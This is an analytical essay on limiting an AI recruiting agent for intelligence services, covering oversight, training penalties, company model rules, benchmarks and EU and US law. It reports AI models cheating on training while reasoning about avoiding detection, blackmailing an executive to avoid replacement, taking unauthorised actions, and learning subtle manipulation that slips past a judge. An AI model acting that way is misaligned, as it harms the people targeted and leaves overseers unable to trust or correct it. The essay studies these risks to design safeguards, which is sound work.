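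The effect can be large even among experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Judging whether a friendly message exploits someone's loneliness is harder than rating a mammogram, which has a correct rating that a specialist can learn to recognise. An officer who misjudges such a message may never find out.

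People defer to other people as well as to machines, and how much they defer varies. In another experiment in the same paper, wrong medical advice reduced accuracy whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a person, so a senior officer might also defer too readily to a human colleague. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and later drifted back, according to research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that how strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. Approving a message on a console might take one click, while rejecting it would mean writing another one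 or explaining the decision, so a service that wanted honest reviews would have to make rejecting a message as easy as approving it.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, cites two more general criticisms of human oversight. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to do the monitoring, which is what they do worst. Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring humans to oversee government algorithms act as rubber stamps in practice. The best-studied remedy is to make people decide before they see the software's recommendation. This reduces over-reliance, but people like it less than designs that show the recommendation immediately.

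For recruitment, an officer could read the conversation and record whether the person had been treated fairly before seeing the software's assessment. SCSP's console would instead display the software's confidence and its estimate of the target's mood while the officer was still deciding. The service could also occasionally add invented manipulative messages to the queue to measure how many its reviewers caught.

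Unlike a radiologist, who gains nothing from a wrong rating, an officer whose career depends on recruits has a reason to approve whatever produces them. The reviewer should therefore be someone whom the service does not judge by recruitment numbers. SCSP's Digital CI Officer is poorly suited to this role, because that officer's task is to protect the service from hostile intelligence agencies. A counterintelligence reviewer would worry about a target who seemed too eager, since he might be a trap, but not about a lonely man who had sincerely fallen in love with the agent's persona.

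### Whether the agent's rationales can be believed

SCSP expects the hidden rationales to help officers audit the agent quickly and, over time, to "foster human trust in the AI's judgment". More trust is an improvement only if the rationales are accurate. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the software's answer is easier than working it out alone.

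*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes evidence that a model's written account can differ from its internal activity. Anthropic developed a tool that translates this activity into ordinary language. For two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the translations sometimes included a suspicion of being tested that did not appear in the models' answers. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity indicated reasoning about how to avoid detection. Graves, who studies intelligence at The Citadel, a US military college, compares written reasoning to a polygraph, which a spy can learn to pass. The translations are partial, so they provide additional evidence about a model's internal activity but not a complete record of it.

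A rationale can also mislead without concealing anything. Williams and colleagues' chatbot justified its harmful advice as good for the user. To give that advice, it did not need to mention, or even represent, the fact that training had rewarded it. In case A, the agent might record that it wrote to the official because nobody had contacted him for some time, which could be true but would not help a reviewer.

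SCSP's plan to train the agent on officers' ratings could make the problem worse. If officers see the rationales when they rate the conversations, training will favour rationales that officers find convincing, even if the rationales are inaccurate. The service could reduce this risk by hiding the rationales during rating.

Records of what the agent did are harder to fake than its explanations. If it looked up a funeral notice an hour before writing to the widower, a complete log would show the lookup, whatever rationale the agent gave. SCSP asks for explanations based on specific data, and an officer can quickly check a rationale that names a record against the log. But the officer would have to think to check the log, and it would reveal less if the agent had received the whole profile at the start.

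Graves would give this work to an AI counterintelligence officer, a different job from SCSP's Digital CI Officer. Graves's officer would treat the agency's own software as a possible insider threat, checking which data each agent had used, whether it behaved differently when the stakes were high, and whether its answers matched what inspection tools showed. The officer would repeat the checks periodically, as agencies reinvestigate employees with security clearances. Graves is writing about software that helps analysts draft intelligence assessments, but a recruiting agent has at least as much opportunity to misuse what it knows.

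### Warning the person being influenced

Every safeguard so far depends on the service detecting what its agent is doing to someone else; the alternative is to warn that person directly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, tested such warnings with 488 American adults, who asked a chatbot for advice on a subject of their choice. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards something harmful without revealing its aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it would push them towards high-risk decisions.

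About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and participants could open any marked reply to see the tactic, the relevant phrase and the possible motive. On a 100-point scale, participants without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with warnings moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less.

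The warnings worked even though few people confronted the chatbot. Participants questioned its motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages, and in about 40 per cent they carried on without resisting. Their trust in the chatbot fell more than their willingness to act on its advice. The experiment measured beliefs after a single conversation of seven to ten messages, so it can't show whether warnings would still work after months of friendship with a chatbot, or whether people would learn to ignore them.

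This protection can't be used in covert recruitment. If a label told ALMOND that the fellow specialist was a program with a hidden objective, the operation would end, and ALMOND could show the label to the ministry's security staff. An open approach like the one in case A could include a warning that the service had chosen that week because of the funeral, but a service willing to disclose this would probably agree to delay the approach.

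The service could show the warnings to its officers instead. In the experiment, the chatbot labelled its own replies: it had to choose any tactic and motive from a list before writing each one. A service could build its agent in the same way and display the choices on the console. But an agent that had learned its habits through reward might not choose tactics by name, and its stated choices would be open to the same doubts as its rationales. The experiment also does not show that warnings would help an officer protect a stranger's interests, because the people it tested were protecting their own.

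ALMOND's ministry has a better reason to want such a tool, since it could warn its own staff when a new online friend seemed to be cultivating them. But the ministry would have no access to the foreign agent's plans, so it would have to infer manipulation from the messages alone, a task on which the experimenters' own classifier barely agreed with human judges.

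## Writing, training and testing limits into the agent

A monitor has to catch each manipulative message after the agent has written it. If the agent seldom wrote such messages, the monitor and the officers behind it would have much less to catch. Developers can try to make these messages rarer by changing what the training score counts.

### Penalising manipulation or forbidding it

One remedy is to deduct points. A separate program, the judge, reads each training conversation and flags any manipulation it finds. The developers then train the agent to maximise:

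*S* − *λD*

Here *S* is the share of conversations that end in recruitment, *D* is the share that the judge flags, and *λ* (lambda) is the size of the penalty. The alternative is to train the agent to maximise *S* under the constraint that it use only permitted tactics. With a penalty, training still favours manipulation wherever the gain in recruitment outweighs the penalty, whereas under a constraint no number of extra recruits can make up for a forbidden tactic.

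Suppose honest conversation recruits 20 per cent of people and exploiting their grief recruits 26 per cent. If the judge catches the appeal to grief 70 per cent of the time, the average penalty for using it is 0.7*λ* per conversation. That penalty outweighs the gain of 0.06 when *λ* is above 0.086. Now suppose the agent also tries a subtler appeal that works just as well but never mentions the death, and the judge catches it only 10 per cent of the time. *λ* must then exceed 0.6 to remove the subtler appeal's advantage.

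| | Honest conversation | Obvious appeal to grief | Subtle appeal to grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Judge flags | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| Score if *λ* = 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| Score if *λ* = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Score if *λ* = 0.7 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.19 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the agent would learn to replace obvious appeals with subtle ones. The developers would see fewer flags and might conclude that the agent had become more honest, when its manipulation had only become harder to detect.

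Setting a very high penalty to be safe would also punish honest conversations, because judges raise false alarms. If this judge flags 5 per cent of honest conversations, it is only five percentage points more likely to flag the subtle appeal than an honest conversation, and *λ* has to exceed 1.2. Above 4, honest conversation scores below zero on average, so the agent would score highest by not writing to anyone. If the judge flagged honest conversations as often as subtle manipulation, no penalty would help.

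A penalty that works on average can also fail to protect the people who most need it. In an earlier example, manipulation raised the success rate from 10 to 40 per cent among the most vulnerable 2 per cent of people. For them, even the obvious tactic remains advantageous until *λ* reaches 0.43. A penalty of 0.1 would teach an agent to leave most people alone but keep manipulating the vulnerable, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did.

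With a constraint, the developers don't have to choose *λ*, but they still need a way to recognise the forbidden tactics. Suppose they discard every conversation the judge flags and train the agent to imitate the remaining successes. The obvious appeal now produces an unflagged success in 7.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 20 per cent for honest conversation, so the agent soon stops using it. The subtle appeal produces an unflagged success in 23.4 per cent, so the agent learns to use it more often despite the ban. If it started in 5 per cent of conversations, it would reach 20 per cent after ten rounds of training.

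Some constraints don't need a judge. The service could keep funeral notices out of the agent's data, and a simple program outside the model could block any message to someone whose close relative had died in the past six months. The agent couldn't get round that block by changing its wording, though the block would fail if the death wasn't in the service's records. In the example, if the service gave up the appeal to grief altogether, it would gain six fewer recruits in every hundred conversations.

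### Training that continues after release

SCSP recommends continuing to train its agent once it is in use, by collecting transcripts and outcomes from each operation, including the answer to "Did the operation succeed?", and using them with officers' ratings to refine the model. This could restore the incentive that SCSP warns about. Even if the original developers carefully penalised manipulation, the appeal to grief would regain its six-point advantage if later training rewarded success alone.

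Suppose the original training had reduced the appeal to 1 per cent of conversations. Each later round that kept only the successes would raise the appeal's odds by 30 per cent. It would appear in 12 per cent of conversations after ten rounds and about two-thirds after 20. A real service would recruit too few people for the change to be this smooth, unless it trained on something more frequent, such as replies.

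SCSP wants any significant retraining to go through the same tests as the original model. It also recommends that a red team, a group that tries to make the system misbehave, attack the agent before each major release and about every six months, with outside experts taking turns. These precautions are useful, but they would catch the problem only if the tests could detect its subtle form. It would be safer to also apply the original penalty or constraint in every later round of training, so that training never rewarded a banned tactic for succeeding.

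### What the companies' rules would forbid

A service that built its agent on a commercial model would start with the rules the model's developer had trained into it. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft, which included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the model was to give the scientific consensus and then drop the matter. This default would have stopped an agent from recruiting at all, whether honestly or by manipulation. But it was only a default, and the draft left everything outside its firm rules to the developers and users of each application.

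By October 2025 the Spec contained a narrower and firmer commitment. OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models, in any deployment, for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and reports that this commitment and the others like it are unchanged.

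Taken literally, the promise rules out the feigned romance in case B and the false flag in case D, which count as manipulation under all five definitions compared earlier. It is less clear whether it rules out the message timed to a bereavement in case A, because the promise doesn't define manipulation. The offer of treatment for a child in case C is probably not manipulation, but it may break a different rule. One of the Spec's "root" rules, which no customer can override, is to avoid behaviour that could violate the law, and Mowshowitz notes that the new version emphasises "applicable laws". The parent would be committing a crime at home by accepting the offer, but the service's country might permit it, so a model applying the rule would have to know which country's law counts.

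The October 2026 version also has five organising values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". An agent that timed its letters to follow funerals would weaken that ability.

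However, the Spec is mainly about serving the people who give the model instructions, and a recruitment target is not one of them. It ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of an application's developer, then the user's. An intelligence service would be the developer, and the official might count as a user, whose wishes rank below the service's. His emails might instead reach the model as the output of a software tool, and the 2025 version gives such text no authority. If he wrote "please stop contacting me", the model would have no duty to obey him as it would obey the service. The value of care offers him more protection, because it covers the circumstances of anyone affected by the model's work.

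OpenAI does not want its models to settle such conflicts by conscience. It writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants them to follow the ranking even when some people would disagree with the result, because otherwise OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them. That worry is reasonable for a product with so many users, but the policy means OpenAI would want the model to carry out any order from the service that got past the fixed rules, whereas a troubled officer might object. The official's protection would depend heavily on how well those rules were written.

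Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as rules of action, but says the constitution Anthropic has written for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue. The difference could matter in a case nobody foresaw. A rule about widowers would not protect a man whose son has gone missing, whereas a model that had learned to care about grieving people in general might leave him alone too. However, an inspector can check a model's conduct more easily against a rule than against a virtue, and a service would find it harder to predict when a model guided by virtues would refuse. Neither approach was enough in the British government test described earlier, in which agents running models from both companies did things nobody had authorised.

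Two additions to OpenAI's Spec are relevant to that kind of incident. One bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly, so an agent forbidden to feign love could not have another program do it. The other is a root rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This might help if an agent mistook a real person for part of an exercise. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. The gap is serious for a recruiting agent, because changing the official's mind is the purpose of its task, not a side effect.

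The sentence containing OpenAI's promise makes no exception for governments. But a company can change its promises, and a service can choose another supplier. The service could also download a model that anyone may modify, then train it for recruitment. As Williams and colleagues' experiments showed, the model's existing safety training may do little to prevent this.

Some of OpenAI's commitments don't extend to its business customers. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised people transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged organisations that build their own applications to do the same but didn't require it, so a covert service would keep its rules hidden.

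### Refusing bad tasks and behaving well in permitted ones

These rules protect people only if the model follows them. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the document. *SpecEval* (2025) also found significant gaps between developers' published rules and how their models behave.

Much safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but the developers of a recruiting agent would want it to accept its task and behave decently while carrying it out. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, tested both refusal and conduct with a set of simulated conversations called PersuSafety. They wrote 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as running a financial scam, and 100 ethically neutral ones. Eight models played the persuader, and GPT-4o played the target. A persuader could keep trying after a rejection, for up to 15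 turns. People checked whether each model had refused the task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversations for 15 unethical tactics, from 0 if a tactic was absent to 2 if it was clearly present. People who checked its scoring found it 92.6 per cent accurate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, accepted most of them. But when Claude accepted a task, it relied heavily on unethical tactics. Testing only for refusals would have made Claude look like the safest of the eight models.

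The comparison isn't quite fair to Claude, because the researchers scored each model only on the tasks it had accepted. Claude accepted relatively few, and they may have differed from those Mistral accepted. More capable models also write more elaborate appeals, which may be easier to recognise as tactics. And Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded its own work, though that more plausibly improved its score than worsened it.

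The neutral tasks are better evidence, because they gave the models no obvious reason to refuse. In one version of the experiment, the persuader knew nothing about the target's weaknesses. In another, it was told, for example, that the target was anxious, gullible or eager to avoid conflict. With this information, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for making the target feel guilty rose from 0.70 to 1.28. A small Llama model's score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07. The models used the weaknesses they were told about even though the goals were harmless and nobody had rewarded them for recruiting anyone.

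This is direct evidence against giving an agent the kind of profile MARA compiles. It also suggests that training a model to refuse bad goals doesn't reliably teach it to avoid bad methods. However, the models used deceptive information far less when the goal was neutral than when it was unethical.

GPT-4o did slightly worse under pressure. When it had a deadline, a penalty for failure or competing demands, its average score across the tactics on neutral tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.29. The increase was larger with targets who disliked conflict, from 0.22 to 0.32. These changes are small on a two-point scale, but a service that told its agent to meet a recruitment quota would add the same kind of pressure.

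The scores describe how models behave towards simulated people, each with one prominent weakness, and developers have since replaced all eight models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the gap between refusing and behaving well is still worth testing for, because a test of refusals cannot reveal it.

### Keeping knowledge of human weakness out of the model

*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Skladany, 2025) proposes a legal ban on training AI models on behavioural economics and neuroscience, so that they learn less about the human weaknesses they could exploit. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, calls such bans "datarails". They would cover research on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, why people copy others and fear losses more than they value gains, and how time pressure, rewards and punishments influence the brain. He argues that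 regulators have focused on models' outputs, and that it is nearly impossible for filters to catch every harmful one.

The idea has some support in how reward training works. Training cannot reinforce a tactic that the model never tries, however effective it would be, and a model that had never come across the idea of false urgency might never try it.

Models don't need textbooks to learn how to manipulate people. Skladany opens with an experiment by Anthropic in which several companies' models found out that they were about to be replaced and often threatened to expose an executive's affair. A model could learn this kind of blackmail from novels and films, where it is a familiar plot. Letters, sales patter and advice columns contain most of the other tactics. A model that varied its wording could also find a tactic by chance, and reward training would then make the model use it more often.

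The ban would have drawbacks too. Programs that judge or monitor agents to protect people have to detect manipulation, so they would need the forbidden research, or at least a good description of the tactics. A model that helps doctors explain an operation should take into account that patients react differently to a survival rate and a death rate. Lawmakers could allow exceptions for such uses, but they would then have to keep the exempt models from anyone who wanted to manipulate people.

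The proposal would do least against an intelligence service. SCSP wants developers to fine-tune the agent on the methods of experienced case officers, which would restore much of what the ban had removed. The ban might do more for consumers and voters, Skladany's main concern, because the companies that serve them would be easier to regulate than a secret agency.

A narrower version looks more promising for recruitment. A service can't remove a model's knowledge that bereaved people are lonely, but it can withhold the fact that a particular official has just lost his wife. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, hiding the target's weaknesses reduced the use of unethical tactics without changing the model. The agent could receive the official's job, languages and published views, while a separate program kept the rest of the profile. The agent could still discover weaknesses, however. The official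 might mention his wife's death himself, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot still picked out susceptible users when their background notes didn't describe them as gullible. Splitting the profile would also remove much of the tailoring that attracts SCSP to the technology.

### Tests before release

Developers have to test whether the limits they choose work. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for "dark patterns", a term from web design for tricks that steer users against their own intentions. They gave each model 660 prompts once, each written to provoke one of six kinds of dark pattern, and had three of the 14 models check all the replies for the pattern the prompt targeted. These three found the pattern in 48 per cent of replies on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo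 and Llama 3 70B.

The average doesn't estimate how often people encounter manipulation in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to bring it out. It also combines very different faults, including promoting the developer's own products and being willing to produce harmful material, which need not involve manipulating the user. Two categories are closer to recruitment. The models tried to create a sense of friendship in 77 per cent of the relevant conversations, and presented themselves as something other than a chatbot, such as a person, in 35 per cent. The second figure ranged from 1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B.

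An agent like MARA would do badly in both categories because its designers had told it to pose as a friendly human. DarkBench could not distinguish a false name the service had approved from a false romance it had forbidden, so a service would need a test built around its own rules.

How a model ranks also depends on the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of dark patterns in DarkBench but was among the worst models in PersuSafety once it had accepted a task. DarkBench examined single replies to a user, while PersuSafety gave the model a goal and up to 15 turns to achieve it. PersuSafety's setup is much closer to recruitment, though still far shorter than months of cultivation.

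A test can also measure whether a model tries to persuade people, whether or not it succeeds. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes one such test, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, in which both open and commercial models often tried to persuade people on harmful topics when told to. The paper investigates whether models can also develop this tendency without being told to, for example after developers train them for harmless persuasion. The operators of a service that began with a harmless pilot project, such as encouraging their own staff to follow security rules, would have reason to run the same test before reusing the model.

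Kran and colleagues suggest that developers could use DarkBench to train the patterns out of their models. This might well help, but it would spoil DarkBench as a test of those models. Training against a judge favours whatever the judge misses, so a model can learn to score well while keeping subtler versions of the same patterns. Developers should keep the final test, and the judge that marks it, out of training. They should also use more than one judge, because Kran and colleagues found signs that Gemini was more lenient than the other two judges when checking whether models in its own family favoured their developer's products.

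The most informative test of a recruiting agent would change one fact at a time. Testers could give the agent pairs of simulated officials who are identical except that one has just lost his wife, and compare when the agent writes to each and what it says across hundreds of pairs. They could do the same with debt, illness, loneliness and a missed promotion, and report each result separately.

Testers also need to run enough conversations. If an agent manipulated 1 per cent of recently bereaved people, the testers would need about 300 conversations with such people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Running that many is easy when software plays the officials, but 300 is enough only if the judge catches every case. If the judge catches only one in ten, 300 conversations with no manipulation flagged are consistent with an agent that manipulates nearly 10 per cent of the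 bereaved people it writes to. More conversations would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but people would still need to read a sample closely to find out what the judge was missing.

### When a model is too persuasive to release

Several AI companies also decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and test for them before release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and defines it as the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale".

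AI companies have disagreed about whether to list persuasion among the severe risks they track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the severe risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, and said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political use and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

Two arguments support OpenAI's choice. Harm from persuasion usually builds up over many conversations, so a company has some chance to notice it and respond. It would not have that chance after someone used a model to make a biological weapon. The ability to persuade is also hard to separate from the ability to explain things well, so a company that withheld every persuasive model would withhold many useful ones. But behaviour rules are a weaker safeguard if the model doesn't fully follow them, and OpenAI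 admitted that same year that its own models didn't. The rules also do little once a customer has retrained the model for another purpose. A test of the model's ability to persuade can warn the company before it hands the model over.

Even a strict threshold would give a recruitment target limited protection. It measures what a model could do to people, not what an agent built on it would do under a particular intelligence service's instructions, so a model could pass and still learn to exploit grief in later training. Microsoft's definition also refers to distortion "at scale", which fits an election better than espionage. A service that manipulated 20 officials into risking prison would seriously harm each of them, but the harm would be far below a threshold designed for whole populations.

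## Law, official oversight and ethics review

Legislation is harder to escape than a company's own thresholds, which the company can revise, as OpenAI did, and which a customer can avoid by retraining a model. The European Union bans some manipulation by AI, while American and British laws mostly regulate the agencies that might use it.

### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that meets three tests:

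- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Intelligence services are largely exempt, but police forces are not. So suppose a police force in an EU country uses an AI agent to try to recruit the people in the four test cases as informers against a criminal gang.

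The Act doesn't define the techniques. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, describe manipulative techniques as typically exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors". One example is a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The message timed to a bereavement (case A) works similarly. The feigned romance (case B) and the false flag (case D) are deceptive. The open offer of treatment for a sick child (case C) is neither deceptive nor clearly manipulative.

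Under the guidelines, the ban applies even if nobody intends the manipulation. It covers a system that learns to deceive through reinforcement learning because deception improves its performance, which is the danger SCSP describes. It also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it is wider than a definition based on hidden influence. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the developer has taken suitable precautions against serious harm.

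The test of distorted choice is harder to apply. An informed decision requires knowing the options, the risks and how the AI might affect one's own behaviour. A regulator normally asks how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets, but may consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. The regulator can act before harm occurs, but needs a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

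In an earlier example, an appeal to grief recruited 26 of every 100 people and honest conversation recruited 20. If the appeal deterred nobody, 20 of those 26 would have agreed anyway, and nobody could identify the other six. Comparing the two rates would still show that the technique can change decisions. The police force would hold the records needed for this comparison, so a regulator would have to demand them.

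Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the guidelines give more weight to harm that is severe or irreversible. The risk of a gang killing an informer easily meets this test. But the ban doesn't protect people from manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. For example, the guidelines would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the Act prohibits process harm only when it is likely to lead to serious outcome harm.

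Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", again if significant harm is likely. It might cover case C if the parent couldn't afford treatment because of extreme poverty, but it would not cover a parent with an ordinary income whose country lacked the treatment.

### Cohen's criticism of the first draft

The original 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups made vulnerable by age or disability. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) argued that the proposal missed the main danger, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in how a particular person makes decisions.

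Her first objection was that subliminal techniques hide the content of a message, for example by flashing an image too quickly to see, while manipulative AI usually hides the intention behind a message that the person can read. ALMOND could read every word MARA wrote without learning why MARA was writing. The final text largely meets this objection by also covering manipulative and deceptive techniques.

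Cohen also objected that the draft treated only some groups as vulnerable. Lawmakers added social and economic situations to the list, but it still consists of groups. The guidelines say that loneliness and grievances fall outside Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can experience them, though exploiting them may break Article 5(1)(a). Lonely people therefore have weaker protection than children or people with disabilities, because a regulator must also show that the system appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision, which Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require. Most of the people MARA looks for would have this weaker protection.

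Her third objection, that transparency rules are inadequate, still has merit. A notice that says "you are talking to an AI" doesn't tell people that the AI chose to try to persuade them this week because of a funeral. The guidelines acknowledge that people may be manipulated despite such notices.

### Disclosure, codes of practice and enforcement

The EU AI Act's rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It would bar a private company in Europe from having an AI agent pose as a fellow specialist, as MARA did. But the Act exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. A police force with legal authority for undercover work could therefore conceal that its software is not human, though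 it would still have to obey the ban on harmful manipulation.

Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of harmful manipulation. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they are doing so. It covers the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations, and also among people who make high-stakes decisions. That second group makes it more relevant to espionage than Microsoft's definition. Yet, like the companies' own thresholds, it has little hold on what a customer later trains the model to do. (The code that more than 180 organisations have signed, according to Xinhua, is a different one, about labelling AI content.)

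In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. It added no new protection against manipulative conversation.

A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a police force might face a much smaller fine or none. Sources give different dates for the start of enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but that nobody had announced any enforcement action a year after they took effect. Xinhua reported that enforcement would begin in August 2026.

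Anyone affected may complain to a regulator, but people often do not know they have been manipulated, so an effective regulator would need to inspect systems without waiting for complaints.

### The exemption for national security

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the current wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this exemption applies regardless of who carries out the work, so a contractor running a recruiting agent for an intelligence service would also be exempt.

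Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, which the German data protection firm DATUREX quotes, exempts a civilian product when someone uses it for national security. The company that sells the product to ordinary customers must still obey the Act, so the product might come with some safeguards. But nothing in the Act would stop a security service from removing them.

The line between police work and national security is less clear. According to the guidelines, preventing terrorism can be a matter of national security, but police work against threats to public security falls under the Act. A police force that used one agent on both terrorist cells and drug gangs could not claim the exemption for all its work, because the exemption applies only to systems used exclusively for national security.

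The Act also exempts systems based outside the EU if people use their output in the EU exclusively for national security. The wording does not specify whose security, so read literally, it could exempt a Russian or American AI agent trying to recruit a French official. A court might reject that reading, since the exemption begins by protecting the powers of EU member states. A foreign spy agency is unlikely to pay a fine, so in practice France would rely on its espionage laws and counterintelligence service.

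The EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from most duties, but the guidelines do not count crime as personal. Romance scammers who use chatbots to target Europeans could therefore break the Act. Fraud law already covers these scammers, so the Act matters more for the companies whose tools they use.

### American intelligence rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 5. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended, governs how American intelligence agencies collect information. SCSP would treat an AI agent as an extension of the agency that runs it, bound by the same rules as a human officer.

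Those rules mainly protect Americans. The order requires "full consideration of the rights of United States persons", a category that includes citizens and permanent residents. If the agent picked up information about an American while cultivating ALMOND, the agency would have to limit how it kept and used that information. ALMOND, a foreigner abroad, would get almost no protection from these rules.

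Surveillance law might not help ALMOND either. SCSP thinks that receiving messages someone voluntarily sends to an undercover officer may not count as intercepting them, even if the officer is software. However, secretly mining an American's private social media might require a court order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). SCSP would leave the details to government lawyers.

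The order's rule on human-subjects research could matter more than the provisions SCSP discusses. Intelligence agencies may conduct such research only under guidelines from the federal health department, which include rules on informed consent. SCSP imagines an unconstrained AI agent "performing automated testing of various recruitment tactics at scale". An agency that tried guilt on half its targets and honest argument on the other half would be running much the same comparison as an academic experiment, but with real risks for the people involved.

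An intelligence agency could probably avoid ethics review of its research on persuasion. Since 2018, federal research regulations have excluded intelligence work that an agency itself classes as operational. The agency might therefore not need an ethics committee's approval to test whether guilt persuades people to commit treason, although a university would need it to test whether guilt persuades people to sign a petition.

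In October 2024, the Biden administration issued rules on AI in national security that prohibited inferring a person's emotional state from data about them without a lawful and justified reason. That could have restricted the mood analysis in SCSP's design, though an agency might argue that recruitment was such a reason. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the broader AI order behind these rules and told officials to review the policies based on it. The prohibition is therefore a poor basis for a safeguard, even if the review left it intact.

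### SCSP's plan for oversight

SCSP wants each agency to update its procedures for applying Executive Order 12333, subject to the attorney general's approval. The new procedures would state that an operation run by AI needs the same approvals as one run by people, and that an agency has "collected" any data its AI acquires. This would stop an agency from arguing that the rules don't apply because no human read the data. The CIA's director would also issue guidance barring an AI agent from recruiting certain groups, such as Americans or allied officials, without higher authorisation.

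Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, would have staff trained to examine the agent's logs. Each agency would also appoint an AI oversight officer, who could make surprise inspections. Staff would have to report misuse immediately. Technical experts would periodically audit the training data and algorithms in secret, looking for bias, rule-breaking and unintended behaviour.

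An audit of the training data could find a problem that people reading individual messages would miss, such as a reward that counted only recruitments. Surprise inspections would also make it harder for an agency to tidy up its records beforehand.

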